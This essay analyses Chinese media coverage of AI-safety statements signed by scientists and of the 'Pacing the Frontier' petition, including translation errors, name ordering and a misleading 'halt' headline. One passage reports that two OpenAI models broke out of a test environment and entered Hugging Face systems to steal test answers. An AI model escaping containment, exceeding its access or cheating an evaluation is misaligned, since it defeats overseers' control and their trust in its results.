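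The signatories want governments and developers to make a legally binding agreement on the levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests before a model's release and, if necessary, a delay. Trusted defenders would get early access so that they could fix weaknesses. To guard against biological attacks, the statement recommends that governments require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. It also recommends that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. Nobody can recall such a model once it has been released. The scientists again differ in emphasis from the Chinese government, whose Initiative promotes open-source terms as a way to spread AI widely.

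All of this appears in the official Chinese translation, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) published in full on 27 May. The translation gets two figures wrong, so a journalist who copied it faithfully would have repeated both errors. Where the English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿) and tens of millions of lives (数千万), which makes the money about ten times smaller and the deaths about ten times higher.

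### Whose names come first

Tsinghua AIR's headlines for the Venice and London meetings both name Bengio, Yao and Zhang, in that order, and omit Russell, the fourth convener. The opening sentence of each article starts with Zhang, the institute's founder, while the notice from Yao's institute starts with Yao. AIR's headline for the Beijing meeting lists Hinton and Bengio ahead of Zhang and leaves out Yao. These are university notices, and each institute naturally promotes its own dean.

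Huanqiu had no dean to promote, but its headline on the Shanghai meeting follows a similar pattern, naming Hinton, "the godfather of AI", first and Yao second. The headline uses Hinton's fame to attract readers, and the text then gives Yao precedence, listing him before Hinton, Bengio and Russell. AIR's notice on Ditchley Park went further. CHAI had listed Russell second, after Bengio, but AIR moved all four signatories from Chinese institutions up behind Bengio, which put Russell sixth. It also put his authorship of the standard textbook before his name.

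## Statements on AI risk signed by Chinese scholars

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have also signed warnings outside the dialogues. Chinese scholars signed three documents published between May 2023 and October 2025, each with greater demands than the last. No Xinzhiyuan article on any of the three is available. The one available article, from July 2026, covers a petition by staff of leading AI companies, most of them American. It is a comparison case, but also the best evidence of how Xinzhiyuan treats a public warning about AI.

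### From one sentence to a prohibition

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released the first document, a single sentence, on 30 May 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no law, budget or deadline. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed on other questions could sign, and so that experts who were privately worried could see how many others shared their concern.

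TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, reported the next day that three Chinese experts had signed: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan (詹仙园) of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists a fourth signatory from a Chinese institution, Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. TechNode may have missed him, or he may have signed later. The names the organisers display do not include Yao.

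Yao did co-write the second document, the joint article of October 2023, with 23 others including Zhang, Xue Lan, Bengio and Hinton. *Science* published the revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In it, the group asks large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, the same share that the Ditchley signatories wanted. The group also asks governments to prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. The group wants some of these policies to take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones, because legislators may be too slow to respond to each new model.

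Yao and Zhang both signed the third document, an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The statement is a declaration of principle and much less of a plan than the *Science* paper, since it doesn't say who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure scientific agreement.

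Even so, the prohibition goes well beyond what the Chinese government has asked for. It would also forbid what Xinzhiyuan said it was fully committed to in its "summons to heroes" post. An article about Yao's signature could have shown how the outlet covers a proposal that conflicts with its own stated position.

### Where Chinese scientists differ

In a July 2025 interview, Yao cited the lack of theoretical guarantees for AI safety as a reason for concern. Such guarantees exist in cryptography, one of the fields in which he made his name. Cryptographers can often prove that anyone able to break a certain code could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large neural network will behave well. Its developers can test it, but they learn only how it behaved in the situations they thought of.

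Other senior scientists in China accept that advanced AI is dangerous but draw quite different conclusions. Logogram's essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses mostly Chinese-language speeches and papers to compare three of these scientists.

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. In the same interview he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, a claim the essay calls implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. Huang is also hopeful about machines that surpass people. In 2015 he wrote that a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded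 than humanity, though he admitted that it remained to be seen whether "angels or devils" would arrive.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文), the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance together. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the line on a graph where both rise at the same rate. His laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, whereas Huang's academy has produced little safety research. Logogram is less impressed by Zhou's claim to be building AI that is safe by design, because the programme's main model, SafeWork-R1, seems to have gone through much the same training as any other.

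Zhang Bo (张钹) of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, doubts that people can completely control AI. He has said that if people want intelligent machines, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", and must allow them some initiative. In 2022 he argued that people had already lost control of neural networks, even though the networks were still rudimentary. At the time he worried about deepfake fraud and dismissed concerns about AI weapons. He has since warned of catastrophe if AI develops a "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means goals and plans of its own. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

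Zhang Bo's view is the hardest to reconcile with Yao's. If intelligence requires some freedom from control, the guarantee that Yao finds missing may be impossible to obtain for the systems where it matters most. This could justify either the prohibition or accepting the risk and supervising it closely. Zhang Bo recommends supervision, along with restrictions on machines that surpass human intelligence.

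Some American officials and analysts suspect that Chinese scientists say these things for foreign audiences. Logogram responds that most of the speeches were in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, and that nobody promoted them abroad. It acknowledges that some scientists may take up the subject to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. It also chose these three because they are among the most vocal on safety, so they don't represent Chinese AI researchers in general, many of whom may never have thought much about the issue.

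### "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition Xinzhiyuan covered, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

The blogger thezvi reproduces the petition's text, which is only a few sentences long, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. According to the petition, leading AI companies believe they may soon automate AI research, so that AI systems would build their successors. Progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories write that society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They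 ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The petition's careful wording helped it attract people with very different views. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was too careful. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the replacement of humanity, and that readers would probably assume the milder meaning.

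akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the petition's public list, counts 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed. OpenAI's, Sam Altman, did not, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, although he said in an interview published the same day that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. He told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. That makes the petition less of a revolt by employees than the list of names suggests.

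Chinese readers could also find arguments against calls to slow AI. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), which the Chinese business site Huxiu republished from a WeChat account, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, considered talk of AI doom and centralised regulation the greater danger. It also quoted other critics, who suspected that leading companies wanted to change the rules because they were falling behind. Some Chinese academics had raised the question of motive earlier. In June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it published a warning about self-improving AI.

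### Xinzhiyuan's headline and its article

Xinzhiyuan published its article on 29 July. The available text is 36Kr's English translation, whose headline wrongly refers to halting AI development. The petition's signatories ask for the means to control the speed of one kind of AI research, but a reader who saw only the headline would think that more than a thousand insiders wanted the work to stop.

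The error may not be Xinzhiyuan's. No copy of its Chinese headline has surfaced, and a translator could have rendered several milder expressions as "halt". Other Chinese outlets used the image of a brake that morning. In Huxiu's headline, employees demand that AI brake (刹车), which can mean either slowing down or stopping. 吕 (2026), in *超千名全球AI从业者联名请求美政府支持国际合作，建立AI“刹车”机制*, a one-paragraph report for the financial outlet Yicai, put the word in quotation marks and wrote of a braking mechanism, which is close to the petition's request. 闻 (2026), in *OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手*, an article for Xinzhiyuan's competitor QbitAI, went further, with a headline saying it was time for AI to hit the brakes.

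Translators had trouble with the word "pacing." Yicai called the petition "Mastering Frontier Technology" (掌控前沿技术), and QbitAI called it roughly "Piloting the Frontier" (领航前沿). Neither title shows that the petition is about speed. The Standard, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong, didn't need to translate the word but still overstated the request, saying the signatories wanted help to slow the release of the most advanced models. Overstatement was common in both languages, though "halt" is stronger than most of the alternatives.

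Below its headline, Xinzhiyuan's article gets the main point right, describing the petition's single request as it appears in the petition's text and in Nolan's report. QbitAI's article also has a dramatic headline, but then states plainly that the signatories do not want a complete halt.

Fortune's Chinese edition published a translation of Nolan's report on 5 August under the title *AI行业一众领军人物呼吁美国政府调控AI发展节奏* (Nolan, 2026). The sober headline correctly says that leading figures want the US government to regulate the pace of AI, but the translation is inaccurate in places. It renders "automated AI development" as the development of "autonomous" frontier AI (自主AI前沿技术), which loses the idea of AI building AI, an idea Xinzhiyuan conveyed correctly. A researcher had called it "insane" to hand control to a system that isn't clearly aligned, but the translation calls this only extremely risky.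 It also changes the Trump administration's "few rules" to no rules at all.

The charge of sensationalism therefore applies to the headline but largely not to the body. The correction in the body is only a partial defence, because subscribers see headlines in their WeChat feeds and open only some of the articles, so a false headline will reach people who never read the correction. If the Chinese headline also said "halt", Xinzhiyuan misinformed those people. If 36Kr introduced the word, the error reached only readers of English.

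Xinzhiyuan's choice of quotations is a subtler problem. Much of the article consists of long quotations from signatories. Their comments were public on the petition's website, so Xinzhiyuan could fill the space without interviewing anyone. ChinaTalk describes this kind of repackaging, although here the material came directly from the signatories, not through a Western reporter.

Dawn Song (宋晓冬), a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote one of the longest and most careful comments, at eight paragraphs. She called deliberate pacing "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that might never be necessary and could do more harm than good if badly designed. She wanted rigorous evidence and broad international agreement before anyone used it. Xinzhiyuan quoted her but cut these cautions. Any editor would have shortened a comment that long, but without the cautions she sounds much readier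 to slow AI down than she is, and readers who saw the headline about a halt would have little reason to doubt that impression.

She was not alone among the signatories. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google expected pacing to be extremely difficult. By contrast, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". So a few signatories were willing to consider something like the halt in the headline, but the document they signed did not call for one.

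The article's captions mention that Song and Shengjia Zhao (赵晟佳), Meta's chief scientist, have ties to Tsinghua, where both took their first degrees. This gives Chinese readers a connection to a petition addressed to Washington, and it counts against the idea that only Westerners worry about AI risk. The connection is weak, since both now work for an American company and neither signed on behalf of anyone in China.

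The article does not mention China's own policy, even though the Chinese government had launched the World AI Cooperation Organization less than two weeks before the petition appeared. Any international effort to control the pace of AI development would eventually have to deal with China, so the article leaves out a major part of the problem.

Several signatories had mentioned China in their comments, but Xinzhiyuan quoted none of those remarks. Alex Zhao of OpenAI feared an arms race with China more than rivalry between American companies. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that China "has indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance" and that Americans should work with it. An editor who wanted to flatter Beijing would have used Thiessen's comment, and one who wanted to stir up national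 feeling would have used Moore's. Xinzhiyuan may have wanted to avoid politics, or it may have chosen the most famous names, which would have excluded all three. Censorship alone probably doesn't explain the omission, because Fortune's Chinese edition printed Nolan's passage on the fear that a pause would help China, along with the suggestion of a deal modelled on nuclear arms control.
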